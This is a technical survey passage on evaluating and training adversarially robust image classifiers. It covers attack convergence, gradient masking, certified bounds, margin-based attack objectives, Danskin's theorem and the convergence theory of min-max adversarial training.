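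Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, but a robust accuracy measured with it is only an upper bound on the true value. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, let two of its attacks run past their default limits on 88 CIFAR-10 images. They concluded that the defaults often stop the search too early and that the number of steps needed varies from image to image. The RobustBench leaderboard allows for stronger attacks by listing the best known robust accuracy of each defence next to AutoAttack's figure, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes. Testing a defence with an unusual design requires an attack written specifically against it, because standard attacks come with settings that worked on earlier defences.

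### Checking whether the search has converged

The simplest check is to give the attack more computation. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and confirming that the attack doesn't succeed more often. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues shows what to look for:

| Steps | Restarts | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
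| 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The attack with 40 steps and one start had clearly not converged. Twenty restarts helped more than the additional steps, though they took eight times as much computation.

A loss curve that flattens out is weaker evidence, because it may only mean that the step size is wrong, as Croce and Hein found. The curve's shape is also a poor guide to how robust the network is. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded 20-step PGD attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Adversarially trained networks had similar average loss curves even when their robust accuracies differed substantially. The number of steps before the predicted label changed distinguished them more clearly.

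Wang and colleagues proposed a direct measure of convergence, the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. It is the largest further increase in the loss that the current slope promises anywhere in the perturbation set. For an ℓ∞ limit it has a simple formula:

c(δ) = ε‖g‖₁ − δ·g

Here g is the gradient at x + δ, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The value is never negative, and it is zero if g is zero or if every entry of δ is already at the limit with the same sign as the corresponding entry of g.

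In the example with two peaks, where ε = 1, the slope at δ = 0.5 is 1.2, so c = 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6 and the search should continue. At δ = 1 the slope is 2.2 and c = 2.2 − 2.2 = 0. But c is also zero at the lower peak, δ = −1, and even at δ = −0.1, where the loss is at its minimum. FOSC can therefore show that a search has stopped too early, but not that it has found the highest peak.

On a CIFAR-10 network, Wang and colleagues sorted adversarial examples into 20 groups by their FOSC value. As FOSC decreased across the groups, loss rose and accuracy fell roughly linearly. When they varied the step size used in training, the more robust networks had FOSC values closer to zero, but the loss distributions were almost the same across networks. FOSC is therefore better than the loss for monitoring the attack during training. Liang and colleagues built a similar safeguard into a general-purpose solver,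 which stops only when estimates of stationarity and constraint violation fall below set tolerances or when it reaches its step limit. If it reaches the limit, the user knows that the result needs to be checked.

### Masked gradients

All of these checks assume that the gradient helps the attacker find adversarial examples. A network has masked gradients if its gradients don't help even though adversarial examples exist nearby. FOSC is then misleading, because a gradient close to zero makes c close to zero wherever the search is. Ordinary networks can have this problem when they are extremely confident, because the gradient of the cross-entropy vanishes. Giving the attacker a different objective can restore the gradient.

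Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Each cause of masking had its own remedy:

| Cause | Remedy for the attacker |
|---|---|
| The defence includes an operation with no useful derivative, such as a filter that cleans the image | Run the real defence forwards, but use the derivative of a smooth substitute when computing the gradient |
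| The defence makes random changes to the input or the network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| The defence runs a long loop of computations, through which gradients vanish or explode | Rewrite the input in terms of other variables so that the gradient bypasses the loop |

For a filter that barely changes the image, the smooth substitute can simply be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

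Athalye and colleagues also list five signs of masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradients succeeds more often than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random sampling, with 10⁵ points or more, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger ε doesn't make the attack succeed more often.

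The CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples shows the second sign. It classified 95.1% of images correctly when the attacker ran FGSM on the network's own gradients, but only 53.7% when the FGSM examples were made on a separate, ordinarily trained network. The third sign applies to an early result from Shaham and colleagues, who reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. Mądry and colleagues objected that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, and no classifier can label such an image correctly except by luck.

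Comparing averages can hide the problem, so Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image. There should be very few images on which a gradient-free attack succeeds and a gradient attack fails. Uesato and colleagues ran this test with SPSA. SPSA nudges all the pixels by a small amount h in random directions, then makes the opposite nudge, and divides the difference in loss by 2h. Averaging over many such pairs gives an estimated gradient to follow. Because h isn't infinitesimal, the estimate can reflect a trend that the exact slope at one point misses.

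SPSA reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence that cleans images before classifying them, from 75% to 10%. On a network trained with PGD, it did worse than PGD, leaving 51% accuracy rather than 47%, and it succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. Athalye and colleagues likewise found no sign of masking in PGD-based adversarial training. Gradient-free methods are orders of magnitude slower than PGD, so they are useful for testing a network but not for training one. According to Carlini and colleagues, they also do poorly against defences with random components.

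Passing all five tests doesn't prove that the gradients are sound. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found that researchers had nevertheless begun to treat it as a sufficient test. They argue that it cannot conclusively show whether gradients are sound, particularly for defences that inject random noise.

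### Bounds from the other side

A certificate is a proof that the worst-case loss is at most a certain value, or that no allowed perturbation changes the label. If an attack reaches the certified value, it has solved the inner problem for that image.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, computed such answers exactly. A ReLU unit outputs y = max(0, x). If x is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the unit is equivalent to four linear inequalities and a switch a that is either 0 or 1:

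y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a)

With a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y to equal x. With a = 0, the first and third force y to be 0. The whole network then becomes a set of linear constraints with switches, and a standard solver can search for an allowed input that the network mislabels. The method can handle large networks because many units need no switch. A unit needs none if no perturbation within ε can change the sign of x, since the unit is then always on or always off.

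For one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1, the solver found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exists for the rest. Across the networks in the study, it also found adversarial examples that a strong first-order attack had missed. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used exact search to check attacks by computing the smallest successful perturbation for ten MNIST images on two small networks. Uesato and colleagues cite this work as evidence that PGD is close to optimal on small networks.

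The exact robust accuracy of a large network can rarely be computed, but a certificate gives a lower bound and an attack gives an upper bound. The most robust MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested, at ε = 0.3, had a certified robust accuracy of 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. Its exact robust accuracy on the test set therefore lies within a range of 0.64 percentage points. The CIFAR-10 networks with the highest robust accuracy in the same study had no comparable certificate, so their figures come only from attacks.

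## Choosing what the attacker maximises

An attacker wants the network to predict a wrong label, but cross-entropy measures only how little probability the network gives the correct one. With three or more classes, the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy may therefore leave the predicted label correct, even if another perturbation in the set would change it.

### A high loss without an error

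Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, start from a game in which the defender minimises classification errors and the attacker maximises them. The number of errors has no useful gradient, so most methods replace it with cross-entropy for both players. Robey and colleagues object that this suits only the defender. If an error counts as 1 and a correct label as 0, cross-entropy divided by log 2 is an upper bound on the error, so a defender who lowers it limits the errors. An attacker who raises it is not guaranteed to cause an error, because the upper bound can be high even when the label is correct.

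Their example compares two possible outputs of a network. With ten classes, of which class 1 is correct, it works out as follows:

| Output | Class 1 | Class 2 | Each other class | Loss | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.21 | No |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.71 | Yes |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks A, which is harmless, and passes over B.

With K classes, the correct class can rank first only if its probability is at least 1/K, so a loss above log K always means an error. That threshold is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand. A loss below log 2, or 0.69, never means an error. The loss can therefore be misleading only between the two thresholds, where the prediction may be right or wrong. With two classes, the thresholds coincide and this range disappears. As Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) note in *Calibration and Consistency of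 Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, the highest loss then always occurs where the margin is lowest.

The table doesn't show that one image could lead to both outputs, but Robey and colleagues also give a small classifier for which maximising cross-entropy misses an error within the attacker's reach. Its scores for three classes are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input (0, −1) belongs to class 1 and gets scores of 1, 0 and 0. The attacker may move it by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest, at 0.970, when δ = (0, 0.8), but the scores are then 0.2, 0 and 0, so the label is still correct. At δ = (0.566, 0.566) the scores are 0.434, −0.566 and 0.566, so the classifier picks class 3, yet the loss is only 0.920. The first perturbation lowers the correct score as far as possible but leaves both wrong classes tied just below it, while the second lowers the correct score less and raises the score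 of class 3 above it.

### Maximising the margin instead

Robey and colleagues give the attacker a different function. Let zⱼ be the network's score for class j before it converts the scores into probabilities. The negative margin of a wrong class j is the amount by which its score exceeds that of the correct class y:

Mⱼ(δ) = zⱼ(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ)

The attacker maximises this over both the perturbation δ and the wrong class j. Ties aside, a network mislabels x + δ exactly when some wrong class scores higher than the correct one, that is, when some Mⱼ(δ) is positive. If the maximum is positive, the perturbation that reaches it is an adversarial example, and if it is negative, the perturbation set contains none. Maximising the negative margin is therefore equivalent to looking for an error, but the margin, unlike the error itself, has a slope that the attacker can follow.

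The equivalence holds for any network, but only for the exact maximum. Finding that maximum is still NP-hard, so a gradient search may miss it.

The defender keeps cross-entropy, and training becomes

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x + δ\*, y) ], where δ\* maximises the negative margin

The two players now optimise different functions, so this game is not zero-sum. The training method in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) similarly gives the attacking and defending language models separate rewards.

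Robey and colleagues write that the usual formulation "voids all guarantees" on robustness, which is too strong, because a small worst-case cross-entropy still guarantees a small robust error. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, proves a bound of this kind for a broad class of losses with two labels. The new formulation does give a tighter bound:

robust error ≤ E[ L(θ, x + δ\*, y) ] / log 2 ≤ φ(θ) / log 2

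If A and B were the only outputs an attacker could produce for some image, the true error would be 1, the bound from φ would be 3.18, and the new bound would be 1.03.

To find δ\*, Robey and colleagues propose BETA, short for "best targeted attack":

1. Start a separate perturbation δⱼ for each wrong class j.
2. Move each δⱼ uphill on its own negative margin with a standard optimiser, and project it back into the perturbation set after each step.
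3. After a fixed number of steps, return the δⱼ with the highest negative margin.

Their training method, BETA-AT, runs this attack and then updates the weights to lower the cross-entropy at the perturbation the attack returns. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong classes and so needs nine searches, which makes training much slower. Since BETA-AT uses only one of the nine perturbations, the paper also describes a variant that uses all of them in the update and gives more weight to those with higher negative margins.

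Gowal and colleagues had already used an attack that aims at each wrong label in turn, and one of the four attacks in AutoAttack does the same. Robey and colleagues added a justification for this attack that covers nonlinear networks, and they used the attack in training.

### Does the mismatch cause late overfitting?

Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting, the fall in robust test accuracy late in training, to the use of cross-entropy by the attacker. They trained a mid-sized network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and tested two sets of weights from each run. The "best" set came from the point in training with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images, and the "last" set from the end. The table gives robust accuracy for both:

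| Training, with 10 attack steps | 10-step PGD, best → last | 10-step BETA, best → last | Auto-PGD, best → last |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.74% → 39.90% | 43.64% → 40.21% | 44.36% → 42.62% |
| TRADES | 47.85% → 42.31% | 44.31% → 40.97% | 43.34% → 41.33% |
| BETA-AT | 45.67% → 45.39% | 44.54% → 44.36% | 44.32% → 44.12% |

BETA-AT lost at most 0.3 points of accuracy by the end of training under any of the three attacks. The network trained with PGD lost 6.8 points when tested with PGD, but only 1.7 when tested with Auto-PGD. With this network's final weights, accuracy was 2.7 points higher under Auto-PGD than under 10-step PGD, although Auto-PGD is normally the stronger attack, so the true size of the late drop is uncertain.

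The results are consistent with the proposed explanation but do not rule out others. BETA-AT changes the attacker's objective and also runs nine searches per image instead of one. The paper does not report a control that trains on the best of nine cross-entropy searches, which would help separate the effects of these two changes. Researchers have also proposed other explanations for robust overfitting.

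The gain nearly vanishes if training stops at the best checkpoint, where BETA-AT and PGD training have almost the same accuracy under Auto-PGD, although BETA-AT has higher clean accuracy (85.37% against 83.71%). With 20 attack steps, BETA-AT reaches 45.27% under Auto-PGD, but its clean accuracy falls to 82.11%. The small improvement in the best result suggests that a mismatched attacker is not the main obstacle to robustness.

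The case for maximising the margin is stronger when testing a network. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, accuracy under 30 steps of BETA differed from accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.03 to 0.17 points. The targeted version of Auto-PGD, also with 30 steps and one start, did at least as well on every network. The advantage therefore seems to come from targeting each class with a margin loss rather than from anything specific to BETA.

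### Which wrong class to aim at

An untargeted margin attack saves time by running a single search, which at each step raises the score of the highest-scoring wrong class. Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (2023), show how this can fail. For example, a classifier with scores 2x₁, x₁ and 10x₂ gives the input (1, 0), whose correct class is 1, scores of 2, 1 and 0. The attack therefore targets class 2, but class 2 always has half the score of class 1, so no perturbation of ℓ2 size 0.3 can put it ahead. Targeting class 3 works immediately, because δ = (0, 0.3) raises its score to 3 while class 1 stays at 2.

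The scale of the scores matters as well. Multiplying every score by ten never changes a label, but it takes the cross-entropy for scores of 3, 2 and 1, with the first class correct, from 0.41 to about 0.00005 and nearly removes its gradient. AutoAttack therefore uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the negative margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Here the DLR is −0.5 before and after the multiplication. (The targeted version divides by a slightly different gap.)

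Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), compared these objectives on the same networks, with Auto-PGD running 100 steps each time. They also tried a hybrid that uses cross-entropy in a short initial phase and then switches to the DLR. Their results at ε = 8/255 for one architecture show how much accuracy each attack left:

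| Dataset | Classes | Cross-entropy | DLR | Hybrid | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.67% | 67.29% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 68.27% | 66.21% | 65.11% | 64.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 39.00% | 38.81% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.44% | 31.28% |

Cross-entropy overstated robustness by 3 to 6 points compared with the targeted attack. The gap was widest on the datasets with the most classes, as one would expect from the objection of Robey and colleagues, though vanishing gradients may account for part of it. The hybrid came close to the targeted attack and ran much faster, taking 276 seconds on CIFAR-10 against 1,938. A margin attack would probably lower any robust accuracy measured only with cross-entropy.

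### A reflected loss

Mianjy and Arora also observe that an attacker should maximise a lower bound on the error. With two labels, the defender's loss at margin m is log(1 + exp(−m)). For the attacker, they reflect this curve about the origin to get −log(1 + exp(m)), which is concave in m and never exceeds the error.

Both losses rise as m falls, so the same perturbation in the allowed set maximises both, but their slopes differ. At m = 10, where the network is confidently right, the slope with respect to m has size 0.00005 for the ordinary loss and almost 1 for the reflected loss. An attack that takes steps in proportion to the gradient therefore barely moves when it uses the ordinary loss.

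Mianjy and Arora tested this on a small network given only ordinary training to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. An ℓ2 PGD attack produced an error rate of 0.3% with the ordinary loss and 25.6% with the reflected loss. FGSM reached 23.6% with either loss, because the size of the gradient does not affect its step. They also prove that, for certain two-layer networks, PGD on the reflected loss comes close to the best attack in a limited number of steps, provided some perturbation fools the network by a large enough margin.

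Training on a better attack did not always produce a more robust network. On the digits, error under the reflected ℓ2 attack was 3.4% after training on the ordinary attack and 0.8% after training on the reflected one. On CIFAR-10, where the reflected loss aimed at the most probable wrong class, it made no significant difference. With 16 attack steps at ε = 8/255, robust accuracy was 48.8% with the reflected loss and 48.9% without it. The CIFAR-10 result is some evidence that the attacker's objective is not the cause of weak robustness. It doesn't test the claim about late overfitting, because these networks trained for only 20 passes through the data, and the drop that Robey and colleagues observed came after pass 100.

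### When a low loss means few errors

The defender's use of cross-entropy raises a separate question, which is whether driving the worst-case loss towards its lowest possible value also drives the robust error towards its lowest possible value. A loss for which this holds on every data distribution is called consistent. No convex loss is consistent when there is an attacker, although without one, logistic loss and every other convex function of the margin with a negative slope at zero are consistent.

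*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) gives a short counterexample adapted from *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022). Every input is equally likely to have either label, and the attacker can move any input to any other. The lowest possible robust error is 50%, which a classifier achieves by giving every input the same label. A classifier whose score is 0.01 at one point and −0.01 everywhere else has a robust error of 100%, because the attacker can always find a score with the wrong sign. Yet its worst-case logistic loss is 0.698, barely above the minimum of 0.693. Shrinking the scores towards zero brings the loss arbitrarily close to the minimum, while the error stays at 100%.

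A convex loss allows this because a score of zero is optimal when both labels are equally likely, and a tiny change to the input can flip a score near zero. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that this is the only obstacle. Writing ℓ(m) for the loss at margin m, a loss is consistent under attack if and only if the average of ℓ(m) and ℓ(−m) is below ℓ(0) for some m. The ρ-margin loss meets this condition. It is 1 for negative margins, falls linearly to 0 at m = ρ, and stays there. At m = ρ the average is 0.5, while ℓ(0) is 1, so committing to either label gives a lower average loss than a score of zero. However, this loss is flat wherever the network is wrong, so gradient descent gets no gradient from the inputs that most need correcting.

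Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, showed that no convex loss is calibrated for linear models. Calibration is a version of consistency that considers one input at a time. Bao and colleagues also stated that calibration implies consistency, but withdrew this claim after Awasthi and colleagues found a counterexample. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) extended the result about convex losses to neural networks. In an example from Bao and colleagues, a linear classifier trained with a convex loss had 10.4% of the points close enough to its boundary for the attacker to move them across, compared with 1.2% for a non-convex loss. However, the convex loss gave fewer errors on unaltered points.

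Giving the attacker a margin objective does not fix this, because the failure in the counterexample comes from the defender's loss. With two labels, Robey and colleagues' formulation reduces to ordinary adversarial training, so the counterexample still applies.

How much this matters depends on the data. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) concludes that the convex losses in common use have no useful guarantee of this type, while the ρ-margin loss has one for linear models and for networks with one hidden layer. Frank reaches a milder conclusion by making assumptions about the distribution. If some classifier has zero robust error, as when the two classes lie more than 2ε apart, a model's robust error is at most its worst-case loss divided by ℓ(0), even for a convex loss. For overlapping classes, Frank gives the example of two bell curves of equal width, where the guarantee weakens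 as ε approaches half the distance between their centres. It fails at that point because the attacker can then make the two classes indistinguishable.

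## Updating the weights, and when the procedure provably converges

Once an attack has found a harmful perturbation for each image in a batch, training has to change the weights to reduce the robust loss φ(θ). That requires the gradient of φ with respect to the weights, which is not obvious because changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst.

### The gradient at the worst perturbation

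The usual recipe, which Mądry and colleagues follow, ignores this complication:

1. Hold the weights fixed and run the attack on every image in the batch.
2. Replace each image x with x + δ, and treat δ as a constant from here on.
3. Compute the gradient of the average loss on the altered images with respect to the weights.
4. Take an ordinary gradient descent step.

The justification is a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s. For a single image, write f(θ, δ) for L(θ, x + δ, y), so that φ(θ) is the maximum of f over the perturbation set. Suppose this set is closed and bounded, f is differentiable in θ for every δ, and the gradient ∇f with respect to θ is continuous in both variables. Then the slope of φ in any direction v is

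φ′(θ; v) = max over δ ∈ S\*(θ) of v·∇f(θ, δ)

where S\*(θ) is the set of all worst perturbations for the weights θ. If there is only one, δ\*, then φ has an ordinary gradient, and it equals ∇f(θ, δ\*). Treating δ as a constant is then exactly right.

The linear classifier with weights (2, −1) and input (1, 0.5) provides a check. At ε = 0.25, its worst-case margin is 0.75 and its robust loss is 0.387. Differentiating the formula for the robust loss gives (−0.241, −0.241), which is also the gradient of the ordinary loss at the altered input (0.75, 0.75). A step with η = 0.1 lowers the robust loss to 0.375.

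Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, because a ReLU unit has a kink at zero, where it has no derivative. Mądry and colleagues considered this harmless because training will almost never land exactly on a kink. Liang and colleagues describe a more general version of the theorem that allows kinks. But it requires a property called regularity, which excludes functions such as −max(0, θ), the shape that a ReLU unit with a negative outgoing weight produces.

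The experimental evidence is better. Mądry and colleagues plotted the loss on adversarial examples during training, and it fell steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. But they used PGD to find those examples, and other points in the perturbation set may have had higher losses.

### A step that raises the robust loss

Mądry and colleagues also claimed, in a corollary in their appendix, that when several perturbations tie for the highest loss, the attacker can return any of them. A small enough step against the gradient at that perturbation would then lower the robust loss φ, provided the gradient isn't zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that this is false, because the step can raise φ however small the learning rate.

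The error is in a sign. Let h be the gradient ∇f at the chosen perturbation. The proof applies Danskin's theorem in the direction h. The maximum in the theorem is taken over a set that includes the chosen perturbation, so φ′(θ; h) is at least h·h, which is positive, and φ rises along h. The proof then concludes that φ falls along −h, which would follow if φ had an ordinary gradient. At a kink, φ can rise in both directions. In slides for a seminar at the University of Warwick, Volkan Cevher, one of Latorre's co-authors, gives the example f(θ, δ) = θδ with δ between −1 and 1, for which φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a worst perturbation. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, but a step in either direction raises φ.

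The correct slope against the gradient is

φ′(θ; −h) = −min over δ ∈ S\*(θ) of h·∇f(θ, δ)

So the step lowers φ only if h has a positive product with the gradient at every worst perturbation.

No step could have helped in the example with |θ|, because θ = 0 is already the minimum. The recipe can also fail where a better step exists. Suppose there are two weights and two perturbations, A with loss θ₁ and B with loss −2θ₁ + θ₂, so that

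φ(θ) = max(θ₁, −2θ₁ + θ₂)

(Adding the same constant to both losses would make them positive without changing anything else.) At the origin both losses are 0, so A and B tie. Their gradients are (1, 0) and (−2, 1). The table shows what happens after a step against each of these gradients and against two mixtures of them:

| Step against | New weights | Loss under A | Loss under B | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
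| A's gradient, η = 0.1 | (−0.1, 0) | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B's gradient, η = 0.1 | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Their average, η = 0.1 | (0.05, −0.05) | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| Their shortest mixture, η = 1 | (−0.1, −0.3) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Smaller steps don't rescue the first row, since a step of size η against A's gradient always gives φ = 2η.

The last row uses the shortest weighted average of the two gradients. With weight α on A, the average is (3α − 2, 1 − α), which is shortest at α = 0.7, where it equals (0.1, 0.3). Its dot product with either gradient is 0.1, so a step against it lowers both losses at the same rate. In general, if the shortest weighted average is not zero, its dot product with every gradient being averaged is at least its own squared length, so moving against it lowers the loss at every worst perturbation. If it is zero, no direction lowers φ to first order.

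Near-ties cause the same trouble as exact ties at ordinary step sizes. At (0.01, 0), A is the only worst perturbation and φ has a gradient, but a step of 0.1 raises φ from 0.01 to 0.18. Only steps shorter than 0.015 lower it. Training also tends to create ties, by lowering the highest loss until another matches it. In the linear model of Balcan and colleagues, the best classifier is exactly at a kink, because every perturbation of a feature with zero weight is equally bad. Cevher points out that in neural networks, PGD typically finds several distinct perturbations with similar losses.

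A step that raises φ can still contribute to progress. Suppose the example continues with the usual recipe, always using the worse of the two perturbations and η = 0.1. The first step goes to (−0.1, 0), where B is worse, and the second goes to (0.1, −0.1), where A is worse. After ten steps, seven on A and three on B, the weights are (−0.1, −0.3), the same point the shortest mixture reached in one step. Along the way φ never went below 0 and reached 0.2. These updates therefore produced the right mixture without computing it. Because the corollary is false, it can't support the claim that each update makes progress, but its failure doesn't show that training fails over many updates.

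### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues turned the shortest mixture into a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). A network can have infinitely many worst perturbations, so the method works with a sample of them:

1. Run PGD on the batch M times from different starting points, which gives M altered copies of the batch.
2. Compute the weight gradient for each copy, giving g₁ to g_M.
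3. Find the non-negative numbers α₁ to α_M, adding up to 1, that make α₁g₁ + … + α_M g_M as short as possible.
4. Scale this vector to length 1 and take a step in the opposite direction.

Step 3 is a small convex problem that is easy to solve. Most of the extra computation comes from the M attacks and M gradients, where the usual method needs one of each. The sample also leaves out most of the possible ties. With three perturbations for each of eight images, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 ways to choose one per image, and DDi uses three of them.

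On a synthetic problem, DDi found better directions than PGD training. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues report that robustness rose faster early in training and that training was more stable. The networks in that experiment used smooth activation functions instead of ReLU and had no batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales each unit's values using their average and spread over the batch. For networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, which are far more common, ordinary PGD training still gave better results. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain this. One possibility is that the gradients at different perturbations of the same image mostly point in similar directions, so the ordinary step lowers the loss at all of them and mixing the gradients brings little benefit.

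*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found a problem with step 4 when it applied DDi to a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Under an attack that swaps words for synonyms, accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 20.4% after ordinary training. But DDi had accidentally masked the model's gradients. The model was so confident, at 99.97% on average, that its probabilities barely changed when a word was swapped, and the attack uses those changes to choose its words. When the attacker rescaled the model's scores to lower its confidence, accuracy fell to 23.1%.

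Scaling every gradient to length 1, not the mixture itself, caused the overconfidence. Without the scaling, the DDi model's average confidence was 97.0%, and with it, even an ordinarily trained model reached 99.96%. When the number of PGD steps in training was raised from three to seven, the apparent accuracy fell to 40.1%, but accuracy after rescaling rose to 31.2%. The more accurate training attack therefore made the model more robust, even though it scored lower in the standard test.

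### When the attack falls short of the maximum

Danskin's theorem uses gradients at the worst perturbations, which PGD may not find. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply, and relies instead on the observation that the method works well in practice, at least against the type of perturbation used in training.

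Liang and colleagues show how a poor attack can stop training altogether. Their network has one weight θ and a single data point, and its loss is

f(θ, δ) = max(θδ, 0)², with δ between −1 and 1

At θ = 1 the worst perturbation is δ = 1. The loss there is 1 and its slope with respect to θ is 2, so a gradient step moves θ towards the solution at 0. An attack that starts at δ = 0 never moves, because the slope with respect to δ is zero there. The slope with respect to θ is also zero, so the weight stays at 1. An attack that stops halfway, at δ = 0.5, gives a slope of 0.5 with respect to θ, a quarter of the correct value. If each training step draws a new random start, half of the attacks begin at a negative δ, where the loss is flat, and produce no update. The other half work, so training still succeeds but takes roughly twice as long.

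An attack that finds the wrong peak can also move the weights in a harmful direction, as in the cosine example, where the defender kept lowering one peak while another rose. Mądry and colleagues answer that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller set of perturbations around it, so the step does reduce the loss against an attacker confined to that set. This is true except when there are ties, but the smaller set depends on the weights and on where the attack started. Steps that each reduce the loss against a different restricted attacker may not, together, reduce it against the unrestricted one.

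An inexact attack causes only a limited error in the weight gradient if f is strongly concave in δ, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere by at least μ. If the attack's loss is within r of the maximum, its perturbation lies within √(2r/μ) of the worst one. If the weight gradient also changes by at most K times the distance moved in δ, its error is at most K√(2r/μ). With K = μ = 1 and r = 0.005, for example, the error is at most 0.1. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the FOSC measure of attack convergence, used a similar argument to prove that the gradient of φ shrinks during training until it reaches a floor set by the accuracy of the attack, which a more accurate attack can lower but more training cannot. Without concavity, a perturbation can have nearly the highest loss and still be far from the worst one, and its weight gradient may be completely different.

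### Buying concavity with a penalty

Since no efficient method can find a stationary point for every smooth min-max problem, every proof of fast convergence has to assume something extra. One approach changes the attacker's problem until it becomes concave. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replaced the hard limit on δ with a charge for its size. In a simple version, the attacker maximises

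L(θ, x + δ, y) − (γ/2)‖δ‖²

Suppose the gradient of L with respect to the input never changes by more than K times the distance moved. Then L curves upwards by at most K, while the penalty curves downwards by γ. If γ is larger than K, their sum is strongly concave, so the attacker's problem has exactly one solution and gradient ascent finds it quickly. Because the solution is unique, the new robust loss has an ordinary gradient everywhere, and gradient descent on the weights approaches a stationary point much as it does without an attacker.

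The penalty can make the attack much weaker. For example, the loss δ² + 0.2δ, with δ between −1 and 1, has K = 2 and two peaks, with heights 1.2 at δ = 1 and 0.8 at δ = −1. With γ = 3, the attacker instead maximises −0.5δ² + 0.2δ, which has a single peak at δ = 0.2, where the original loss is only 0.08. In general, the penalised attacker moves no farther than ‖g‖/(γ − K), where g is the gradient at the unaltered input, so making γ much larger than K keeps the perturbations small.

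Nobody knows K precisely for a deep network, and safe upper bounds on it tend to be very large. ReLU networks have no finite K because the slope jumps at each kink, so the method needs smooth activation functions. The penalty also limits the total change across the data rather than the change to each image, so images with steep losses move farther than others. The guarantee therefore covers smaller perturbations than the usual benchmarks do, and it ensures convergence only to a stationary point, where the loss may still be high.

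### What concavity is worth

The problem is still tractable when the attacker's objective is concave but not strongly concave, though the attacker slows the defender's convergence. *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Wu, Gu and Yang, 2026) proves that, in the worst case, gradient methods need on the order of 1/τ³ gradient computations to reach a stationary point of φ to accuracy τ. If the gradients are noisy, for example because each is computed on a random batch, they need on the order of 1/τ⁶. Existing algorithms match both rates, apart from a logarithmic factor in the first.

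φ can have kinks here, so its slope may not shrink near a solution. The slope of |θ|, for example, is 1 however close θ is to 0 from the right. Wu and colleagues therefore measure the slope of a smoothed version, which at each θ takes the lowest value of φ(z) + K‖z − θ‖² over all z. For |θ| with K = 1, this equals θ² near zero, so its slope at θ = 0.1 is 0.2 and shrinks as θ approaches 0. A small slope in the smoothed version means that a nearly stationary point of φ lies close by.

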